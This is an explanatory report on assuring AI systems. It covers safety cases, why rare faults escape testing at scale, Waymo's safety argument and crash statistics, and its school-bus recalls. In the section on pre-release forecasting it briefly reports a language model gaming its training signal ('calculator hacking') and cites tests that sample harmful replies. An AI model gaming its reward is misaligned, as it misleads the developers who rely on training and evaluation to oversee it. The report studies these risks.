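# Assurance of AI Systems in Social Media, Transport, Virtual Assistants and Public Services

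## What assurance means and why wide use raises the cost of a flaw

Assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that justifies confidence in how a system will behave. Engineers developed the practice for reactors, railways and aircraft, whose malfunctions can kill, and are now trying to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Much of that AI is in everyday use. People ride in driverless cars, scroll through feeds arranged by software, ask chatbots medical questions and board up their windows because of a hurricane forecast. When many people use one system, a fault too rare for ordinary testing to find can still hurt somebody every day.

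*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the ethical principles of the US Department of Defense, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. Sufficient confidence is less than certainty, and *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), an introductory guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, likewise distinguishes assurance from a guarantee. It recommends that assurers look for evidence against the system as well as for it.

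People usually want confidence that a system is safe. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the level society will tolerate for that use. No system has zero risk, so somebody has to judge whether the residual risk, which remains after safeguards are in place, is tolerable. That judgement depends on context. For example, an airliner and the same aircraft in military service can have different tolerable risks.

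### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers often use a safety case to set out their grounds for confidence in a system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from a British defence standard: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

An electric kettle can illustrate the parts of an assurance case. The claim is that the kettle is acceptably safe for boiling water in a home kitchen. The argument is that the worst hazard is a fire, which can start only if the element keeps heating after the water has gone. Two devices prevent this: a steam switch that cuts the power at boiling point, and a cut-out under the element that trips when the kettle is dry. Both would have to fail on the same occasion for a fire to start. The evidence might be records of several thousand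 boilings, plus some deliberate dry runs with the steam switch jammed. The case holds only under certain operating conditions (indoors, on a level surface, at the right voltage, with only water in the kettle). People will still scald themselves while pouring, which is a residual risk.

The kettle example also helps distinguish three activities that are easy to confuse. Verification checks the product against its specification. If the specification requires the cut-out to trip within ten seconds, a tester can check this with a stopwatch. Validation checks whether the specification is right for the use. A kettle can pass every bench test and still be too heavy, when full, for the elderly people who buy it. Dstl describes verification as "did we build the thing right?" and validation as "did we build the right thing?" Field monitoring starts after release, when the maker collects and analyses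 evidence from kettles in real kitchens, including those that customers return. For AI, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, gives three purposes for such monitoring: to confirm that the system works in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs and drift, and to catch unexpected consequences when people use the system in new settings.

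Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and other British industries followed after disasters of their own, offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion and the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment. The idea was that a regulator would set goals and leave the operator to show how it met them, which suits any technology that changes faster than rulebooks do. It also lets the party that wants a favourable conclusion write the argument for it. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 drew attention to how a safety case can decay into paperwork. Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that robust evidence of its effectiveness is lacking and that industries adopt it largely because it looks sensible. A safety case is best read as a way of laying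 reasoning open to attack, and its worth depends on whether anyone competent attacks it. (Waymo's case for its driverless cars has the kettle's three parts on a far larger scale.)

### Why learned systems are harder

The kettle's cut-out has a written specification, whereas a component that learns from data has a set of training examples instead, as the National Academies committee observes. The examples may show which pictures are of cats, but they don't specify what the component should do with inputs that fall between or beyond them, so verifiers have little to check it against. Dstl's partial remedy is to write down the few things a system should always or never do and concentrate on those.

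An engineer also cannot find the missing specification by reading the program. Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Many of the techniques that let engineers trust conventional software, such as formal proof and code analysis, therefore do not carry over to AI models, and engineers have to rely more on testing.

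An AI model cannot make a safety-critical system reliable enough by itself. The National Academies committee compares the best score it found on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, with the error rate that designers of safety-critical systems commonly require. The best score was 97.0% correct, an error rate of 3%, while the designers commonly require no more than one error in a billion. The comparison is loose, since mislabelling a photograph is very different from causing an accident, and the ImageNet figure dates from 2019. But the two error rates differ by a factor of thirty million, and a somewhat better model would barely narrow that gap. Engineers have to close it with the rest of the system, for example by adding radar that still works when the camera's software makes a mistake.

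Chatbots can also answer the same question differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always following its most probable wording, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one. For the most resistant model, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge scored the answers, and even rare misjudgements would inflate the results over 10,000 draws, so the exact percentages may be too high. It still seems safe to conclude that testing one answer per request can show only that failure is uncommon.

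The conditions in which a system operates also change. Vehicle makers specify the operating conditions they design for, called the "operational design domain". Khlaaf wants the same for AI in general, because a car that is safe on a clear highway may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Most general-purpose models lack such a boundary. Even within one, systems meet new situations, and the National Academies committee points out that nobody can check before release whether the training data covered all the important ways the world varies.

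The systems also change, so a safety case written for last month's version may not describe the one now in use. Dstl's rule is to test again after every change to the data, the algorithm or the hardware, which is a heavy demand on a company that releases updates continuously. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study with practising engineers, concludes that continuous deployment of safety-critical software requires a corresponding change in how engineers build assurance.

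### The arithmetic of exposure

Dstl distinguishes the risk of a system from people's exposure to it. Exposure grows with the number of copies in use and the time they run. AI systems are used far more than they are tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models handle billions a day.

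Suppose that a fault appears in a fraction $p$ of interactions, at random, and that testers run $n$ independent tests drawn from the same kind of use. The chance that every test passes is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

With $p$ at one in a million and $n$ at 10,000, this comes to $e^{-0.01}$, or 99%, so the fault will almost certainly go undetected. With a billion interactions a day, it then occurs about 1,000 times daily.

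| How often the fault occurs | Chance that it escapes 10,000 tests | Occurrences per day in a billion interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 99.9% | 100 |

Testers would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-a-million fault even once. If they ran 10,000 tests and found no failures, they could rule out, with 95% confidence, only fault rates above roughly 3 in 10,000. The system could still fail about 300,000 times a day.

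Tests often differ from real use. Developers tend to pick difficult or hostile prompts, which expose faults sooner but reveal little about how often ordinary users will meet them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried a more representative method at OpenAI. They took past ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the faults. Across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured in use. When a fault's rate changed appreciably, their method predicted the direction correctly far more often than OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did. However, simply assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model was no less accurate overall.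 They also greatly underestimated a fault they call calculator hacking, in which the model games its training signal, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and finding 35.2.

Their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, or thirty in a million. The fault in the worked example would therefore be thirty times too rare to detect in one of the largest published exercises of this kind. Extrapolation can extend the evidence. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to draw out a bad answer, fit a curve to the ten riskiest, and project the risk for larger numbers of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk, which is useful for planning but falls far short of a measurement.

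### Failing together, and failing quietly

The table treats faults as scattered, which Khlaaf explains is often wrong for software. Hardware components break at random, at rates that engineers can measure, whereas software failures are systematic, meaning the same conditions cause the same failure until someone changes the design. Ten thousand cars running one program all have its flaws, and a single event, such as a power cut that darkens a city's traffic lights, can trigger them all at once, which is called common-cause failure. An average of 1,000 failures a day might mean 1,000 every day, or none for a month and then 30,000 in an afternoon. Tow trucks and emergency services could perhaps handle a steady 1,000 a day.

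Shared causes of failure also make backups less reliable. If the kettle's two safety devices each fail once in a thousand times, and independently, both fail together once in a million. But if both are made from the same bad batch of metal, they may fail together close to once in a thousand times. An AI model and its monitor can have a similar weakness if they learned from the same data, and Dstl tells assurers to look for this. A telecoms engineer in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* wants separate AI systems to produce the code and the safeguards around it, much as a developer should not be the only tester of their own work. This is sound but limited advice, because two models from different companies may have been trained on much of the same internet text.

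Dependence also raises the stakes, because an operator that discovers a flaw cannot assume that switching the system off is harmless. A car that stops when it cannot interpret a situation is safe in a parking space but, in Dstl's example, may not be safe in the middle lane of a motorway or on a level crossing. Withdrawing a service can also harm people who have come to depend on it. A commuter who relies on a transport service may have sold their car, and a lonely user may have come to rely on a chatbot for company.

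The hardest harm to deal with may be harm that builds up unnoticed. Rao and colleagues pass on a question from the literature on incident reporting about how a reporting system should capture harm that is spread over thousands of people and perhaps invisible in any one of them. In a hypothetical case, a disorder affects 1 in 1,000 people a year, and an app with 100 million users raises the rate among them to 1.1 in 1,000. The app causes 10,000 extra cases a year, but no doctor could tell them from the 100,000 that would have happened anyway. Only a comparison between groups of people would find the effect, and somebody would have to think of making it. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that existing incident monitoring relies heavily on news coverage, which favours sudden, photogenic events.

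### Who does the checking

Developers build systems and operators run them for the public, though sometimes one company does both. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a plan from Britain's technology ministry, recognises that assurance can come from the developer, the firm that deploys the system, or an outside provider.

The developer knows the most about an AI system, but it also has a product to launch. Nobody outside OpenAI could have drawn on those 1.3 million conversations, although Williams and colleagues found that public collections of chats gave weaker but still informative forecasts. Business customers can refuse to buy without evidence. Because most organisations buy AI rather than build it, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the technology trade body techUK, treats procurement as one of the most consequential points of control.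 Members of the public, such as passengers or teenagers with phones, lack that buying power and have to take the system as it is.

That leaves independent parties, and DSIT holds that who provides assurance matters to the public as much as how it is done. The British market had more than 524 firms in 2024, but a fairly small share were third-party providers. These providers often cannot get the data, models or internal documents they need, because the companies they examine worry about exposing their secrets. For now, it is therefore easier to establish that an outside assessor is independent than to establish how much it saw. The technical standards for judging systems are also still developing. DSIT convened a consortium to map what information assurers need and to lay the foundations for a profession.

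How much an outsider can see without anyone's permission depends largely on the kind of system. When a driverless car blocks a junction, bystanders film it within seconds. Flaws in driver assistance are harder to see, because an alert driver corrects many of the errors, and a flaw may leave little public trace until a driver is inattentive. A social media feed shows each user a different sequence of posts, so no member of the public sees the whole, and any damage may take months. A virtual assistant gives its bad answers in private, often to people who asked because they did not know, and the consequences can follow within the hour or only after weeks of conversation. Hurricane forecasts are the easiest to check, because within a few days anyone with a map can measure how far the storm was from its predicted track.

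## How Waymo argues that its driverless cars are safe enough

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities. Its cars have Level 4 automation, which means that the software does all the driving within the conditions they are designed for, and nobody on board has to be ready to take over. In a confusing situation, the software can request information from a remote employee, but it stays in control of the car.

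Before each major release, Waymo predicts that the remaining risk will be acceptable and sets out its grounds in a safety case. Afterwards it compares the cars' crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) treats the crash record as a check on the predictions. Outsiders can study that record in detail, but they can see the safety case only in outline, because Waymo has published its method for writing the case but not the case itself. Waymo spokesperson Julia Ilina said in 2023, according to The Verge Today, that companies typically share the full arguments and evidence with regulators, rather than publishing them, because they often contain commercially sensitive information.

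### From the top claim to the tests

Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues at Waymo (2023) describe the company's method in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. Their top claim is that the driverless service poses no unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context according to "valid societal moral concepts". According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), American vehicle safety law and United Nations and European Union rules use the same notion. Both the UN and the EU take human driving as the baseline. The reviewers found it unclear how a developer should deal with anything that accident totals leave out.

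Waymo's safety claim covers the whole taxi service, including dispatch, roadside help and remote assistance. Waymo sorts the service's hazards into three classes. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot caused by sensor placement. Behavioural hazards come from the driving, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running a fleet among the public, such as a stranger getting into a car.

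For each known hazard, Waymo's engineers trace the chain of events from trigger to harm. For example, a parked van hides a crossing, the car fails to slow down, a child steps out, and neither can avoid the other. Waymo could break this chain with a better-placed sensor or a rule that the car slows wherever its view is blocked. Engineers can't do this for hazards they haven't thought of, so Waymo also looks at how often they are still discovering new situations that could cause serious injury.

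The engineers then need acceptance criteria, which state what would count as low enough risk. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve. Some concern whether teams have completed their hazard analyses, dealt with security weaknesses, and verified each requirement or assessed the risk of leaving it unmet. Others concern predicted driving: emergency avoidance, collisions per million miles, obedience to traffic law, conduct near pedestrians and cyclists, situations with a high potential for injury, and how often a car will stop improperly or strand itself. The rest require staff to rate software bugs by their worst plausible result, resolve outstanding risks by set deadlines, and monitor the fleet after release.

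The paper omits the numerical targets, and one criterion has the letter X in place of a percentage. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on which measures to use. That may be sensible for a future standard, but readers learn only what Waymo measures, not how good a result has to be.

Much of the evidence comes from simulation. To predict collision rates, engineers take crashes and near misses from testing and earlier service and simulate how they might have turned out with the new software. They combine these results with observed collisions, estimate a rate for each level of severity, and compare it with an adjusted human rate. Simulation lets them test every release on the same near miss, which they can't do on the road. However, they also have to simulate the other people in the scene. A recorded pedestrian reacted to what the car did, so the engineers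 have to guess what she would have done if it had braked earlier.

Engineers can use closed courses to stage events with real vehicles and people. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024), the German testing company TÜV SÜD took part in closed-course trials in 2024 that tested whether Waymo's cars could recognise a police officer's instructions and cope with an active accident scene. Existing consumer test protocols are less useful here, because tests written for driver assistance are difficult to apply to a car that drives itself, a problem Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues discuss in *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*.

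Waymo runs its public-road trials in stages, first with a specialist in the car, then with employees as passengers and no specialist, and then with the public. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing to start the employee stage in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, while specialists were still riding in its new Hyundai cars.

### One branch of the argument

Waymo argues that each criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the cars meet it. Waymo also records the limits of each argument and the alternatives it rejected, because safety cases tend to collect only favourable facts.

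The branch for collision avoidance rests on a test that Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe. Another road user creates an emergency, and engineers compare the car's response with that of a model driver. They built the model from data on real people's driving, and it represents somebody who is unimpaired and looking at the danger. In simplified form, the branch runs as follows:

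- Top claim: the driverless taxi service poses no unreasonable risk.
  - Claim: when other road users cause an emergency, the car avoids or softens collisions at least as well as the model driver, in every group of scenarios.
    - Subclaim: this criterion is reasonable, because an attentive, unimpaired driver is a more demanding standard than the average driver.
    - Subclaim: the cars meet the criterion.
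      - Evidence: scores from the scenario tests, group by group.
    - Limits: the test covers only emergencies that others start, only a system without faults, and gives weaker evidence about the most severe crashes.
    - Possible objection: a good group score can hide a repeated failure.

The objection arises from the scoring. Each scenario counts for or against the car, depending on whether the car does better or worse than the model driver, and the group passes or fails on the total. If the car does better in 12 of 100 scenarios, equally well in 80 and worse in 8, the group passes comfortably. But if all 8 worse results involve a cyclist coming out of the same kind of alley, the car has a systematic flaw in a situation it will meet again.

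In their 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues accept that aggregate measures alone can miss poor performance in a single scenario, so they combine them with methods that examine individual events. This is a good answer if those methods would catch such failures, but Waymo has not published the part of its safety case that contains the evidence for this.

### Who decides, and who checks

Three tiers of Waymo staff decide on each release. The expert responsible for each method reports how the new software performed. A steering committee of senior leaders weighs these reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board can limit the risk by excluding new conditions such as denser fog, introducing the software gradually, capping the fleet's mileage or assigning more of the miles to cities where the system has driven extensively.

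The committee and the board use judgement rather than a formula to weigh the twelve results together because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet add up such different risks into one number. No criterion formally outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a release. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a firmer order, in which certain failures end the assessment at once and assessors weigh the risks only if there are none. Waymo's approach is more flexible, but makes it harder for outsiders to predict what would stop a release.

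Under its current criteria, Waymo can suspend all or part of the service if the cars do not perform as predicted after release. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company's earlier account of its methods, already included monitoring the cars' performance after release.

Waymo has the safety case written by people who did not develop the methods it describes, and another reviewer checks it for bias, but all of them work for Waymo. In November 2025 Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read its policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme met an industry consortium's guidance and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. They also spent several days observing the remote assistance operation. The safety case audit examined how Waymo builds and manages its arguments,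 but a company could do this well and still set its targets too low.

UL 4600, a standard from the American body Underwriters Laboratories, also leaves the level of those targets open. It sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, so two companies could both conform while running very different risks. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, a safety case must address subjects including risk analysis, testing, data integrity, interaction with people other than drivers, and the vehicle's whole life cycle. UL explains that the developer must also argue, for the first vehicle and for each software update, that it has done an acceptable mix of analysis, simulation, closed-course testing and road testing.

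Conformance to UL 4600 requires an independent assessor. Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, writes in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that the assessor may be an employee, mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, and need not reveal its contents to the public. There is no certificate, and Koopman says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". Waymo takes its definition of a safety case from UL 4600, but its announcement of the TÜV SÜD audit does not mention the standard.

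The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, developed by Habli and colleagues at the University of York, would widen the case. A balanced case weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness, and explains the trade-offs to the people they affect. An integrated case links those social questions to the engineering, and a grounded one follows established safety practice, such as working from hazards. The York team divides the case into an ethics argument, an argument about the whole system, and arguments about the AI models inside it, which treat single-purpose and general-purpose models separately.

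Waymo's published method is strongest at assessing the system as a whole. It has a criterion for pedestrians and cyclists, but Waymo's own experts and managers decide what risk those road users should bear. The BIG approach would require Waymo to show how they, or their representatives, could understand and accept that decision. None of the twelve criteria deals specifically with training data, whereas the York team would want an argument that the examples used to train and test a pedestrian detector suit its task.

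### The crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with a human benchmark and updates the results every few months. The latest figures, published on 24 September 2026, count crashes regardless of fault over 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to the end of June 2026. Waymo's headline result was 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the benchmark.

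| Outcome | What counts | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | Anyone reported hurt, inside or outside the Waymo | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment | An airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or worse | Police record an incapacitating injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

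The crash numbers are calculated from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals treat crashes as random, independent events and the human rate as exactly known, so they reflect only random variation in Waymo's own crash count. The serious-injury result has the widest interval because it is based on only three crashes. Even so, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap between 3 and 58.

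The results have also been stable. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer serious crashes over 220 million miles to the end of March, compared with 92% fewer in an earlier update. Both reported 82% fewer injury crashes.

Waymo's claim that "at least 841 people" avoided injury is stronger than the data support. The number is the difference between 1,024 expected crashes and 183 actual ones, assuming one injured person per crash. Random variation in Waymo's crash count alone could put the figure anywhere from about 812 to 867, and errors in the benchmark could widen that range.

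### Is the comparison fair?

Quartz (2026) described the human drivers in the comparison as "traveling identical routes", but the method is looser than that. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then divides the map into small cells and gives each cell's human crash rate a weight equal to the share of Waymo's miles driven there:

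$$B = \sum_i s_i h_i$$

where $B$ is the benchmark, $s_i$ is the share of Waymo's miles in cell $i$, and $h_i$ is the human crash rate in that cell.

The adjustment can greatly change the estimated reduction in crashes. Suppose that people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. The city average is 3. If a taxi fleet does three-quarters of its driving downtown, its benchmark is 5. A fleet with 1 crash per million miles would then have a crash rate 80% below its benchmark, but only 67% below the city average.

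The reductions Waymo reports for individual cities also depend heavily on the human benchmark. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, a fairly small difference. But the reported reductions are 90% and 65%, mainly because the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 2.49 in Los Angeles. Judging how well the cars drive therefore requires both crash rates, not just the percentage.

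Some differences remain after the adjustment. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. None of the five areas gets much snow, and analysts cited by Quartz point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The results therefore apply to city streets in mild climates and are weak evidence of how safe the cars would be on freeways or in snowy winters.

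The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on roads as they are now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a careful friend would still want a comparison with sober, attentive drivers. Insurance data help address the concern that Waymo's cars have a better record because they are newer. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

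Under-reporting of crashes could bias the comparison in either direction. Waymo has to report even minor crashes to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whereas people often do not call the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human injury rate accordingly. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may not fit its cities. It does not correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes its results on those outcomes look slightly worse than they are.

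The serious-injury count may miss some crashes, because Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown if it cannot get the police report in time. The count is so small that three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to about 90%.

Waymo's employees designed the comparison, and the company profits from a good result. Waymo answers that scientific journals have reviewed the methods, that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, and that NHTSA can investigate its crash reports. These are strong safeguards against calculation errors, but they are less helpful with defensible choices that favour Waymo. For example, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed. Its reason is fair, because police data leave out untouched vehicles too, but the table will therefore omit a crash in which a driver swerves around a badly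 stopped Waymo and hits a tree.

Even if such choices had made Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate twice the true rate, its cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes and 90% fewer serious ones. The remaining problems seem unlikely to add up to an error that large, let alone one large enough to remove the benefit. Waymo's cars very probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same kinds of streets, though the exact percentage is less certain than the headline figure suggests.

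### Too few miles for deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to measure them. A simple rule shows how much. Suppose that an event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials and never occurs. The highest $p$ that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

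$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is why 10,000 chatbot tests without a failure could rule out only fault rates above about 3 in 10,000.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The death rate on US roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. If each mile is a trial, a fleet would have to drive $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would have needed more than twelve years. Waymo's fleet, at its recent pace of about four million miles a week, would need about sixteen months.

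At the end of June 2026, Waymo was less than four million miles short of the required 275 million. It had added about 50 million miles in the previous three months, so it almost certainly passed that distance in July and had probably driven around 350 million miles by early December. But the rule requires those miles to be free of deaths, and Waymo's published comparison does not separate deaths from serious injuries. Because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, its miles would no longer be free of deaths if a speeding driver died after hitting a stationary Waymo. After one death, a fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same conclusion, and after two, about 580 million.

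Even a run without any deaths would support only the claim that the cars were no deadlier than the national average. To show a death rate 80% lower, the fleet would need to drive nearly 1.4 billion miles without a death. The national average is also a poor match for city taxis because it includes rural highways and freeways. Waymo advises against using it. Every substantial change to the software makes the older miles weaker evidence about the current cars.

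Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles for a statistical result on deaths and says it will report one when it has enough. It points out that its software does not speed, drive drunk or get distracted by a phone. It also cites its reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, the software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Together with the fall in serious injuries, this makes fewer deaths likely. The evidence is still indirect, and it would not rule out a rare fault that is usually harmless but can occasionally kill.

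### Errors that an average hides

The average also hides large differences between types of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 404, a reduction of 96%. In front-to-rear collisions, they had 88 where it predicts 169, a reduction of 48%. Waymo can measure this difference because police records sort human crashes into the same types. Many driving errors have no category in these records, and most do not end in a crash.

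Suppose that the software always mishandles a situation that arises once in a million miles, and that one mistake in a hundred injures someone. Over 271 million miles, the cars would make the mistake 271 times and injure people in about three crashes. Waymo's total would rise from 183 injury crashes to 186, which is within the range of about 157 to 212 that chance alone could produce. The reduction compared with human drivers would still round to 82%.

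Waymo's recalls over school buses and closed lanes each concerned a specific driving error. To find such an error, somebody has to count how often the cars met that situation and how often they got it wrong, such as how many stopped school buses they met and how many of those they drove past.

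## Waymo's recalls over school buses and closed lanes

American drivers must stop and stay stopped while a school bus is flashing its red lights or holding out its stop arm. This protects children who step out from in front of the bus, where an approaching driver may not see them. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars began to break the rule, and a year later federal regulators were still asking whether the company's software fix had worked. In 2026 the cars also repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed.

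### The school buses

Waymo described the bus problem in a recall form, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had long designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. On 20 August 2025 it released software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way, and by mid-September it had deployed it widely. With the new software, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. The older design had not caused this problem before, and Waymo did not explain in the form why its pre-release tests had missed the interaction between that design and the new software.

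In the first known case, on 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo told NHTSA that it had detected this through its own field monitoring. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of a school bus and down its far side, near children who were getting off. The two may be the same event, since Waymo did not give a location for the first.

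After video of the Atlanta incident reached the news, NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), based on that single report. There had been no crash. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the investigators reasoned that there had very probably been other cases.

In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing stopped school buses more often and found the fault responsible. Waymo later traced 12 traffic citations to it, the earliest from 25 September. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal release schedule, and Waymo began installing it in stages on 5 November. Every car had it by 17 November, which some news reports give as the date of the update.

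Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras, kept its own count and wrote to Waymo about 19 illegal passes. In one of them, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, the car went by "while the student was still in the road". Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported a complaint from the district's lawyer that five of the 19 came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo reassured the district about its updates. Some of those five cars may not yet have had the new software. But the rollout had finished two weeks before 1 December, so a missing update cannot explain a further case that day, which the district reported according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*.

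On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. The incident counts in news reports differ partly because Austin counted every school bus pass it had documented, whether or not Waymo's new software caused it, while Waymo's count of 12 includes only citations that it linked to the recalled fault.

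The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives the most detailed account of a Waymo passing a school bus after the fix. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. The software sent a remote employee in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

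This failure was different from the one that prompted Waymo's recall. The car had stopped and was waiting, then drove on because of one mistaken answer. The November software could have worked as intended and the car would still have passed the bus. Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who helped write UL 4600, concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully addressed the problem. He expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

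On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a "recall query", RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA did so because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post on the agency's filing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how large the majority is.

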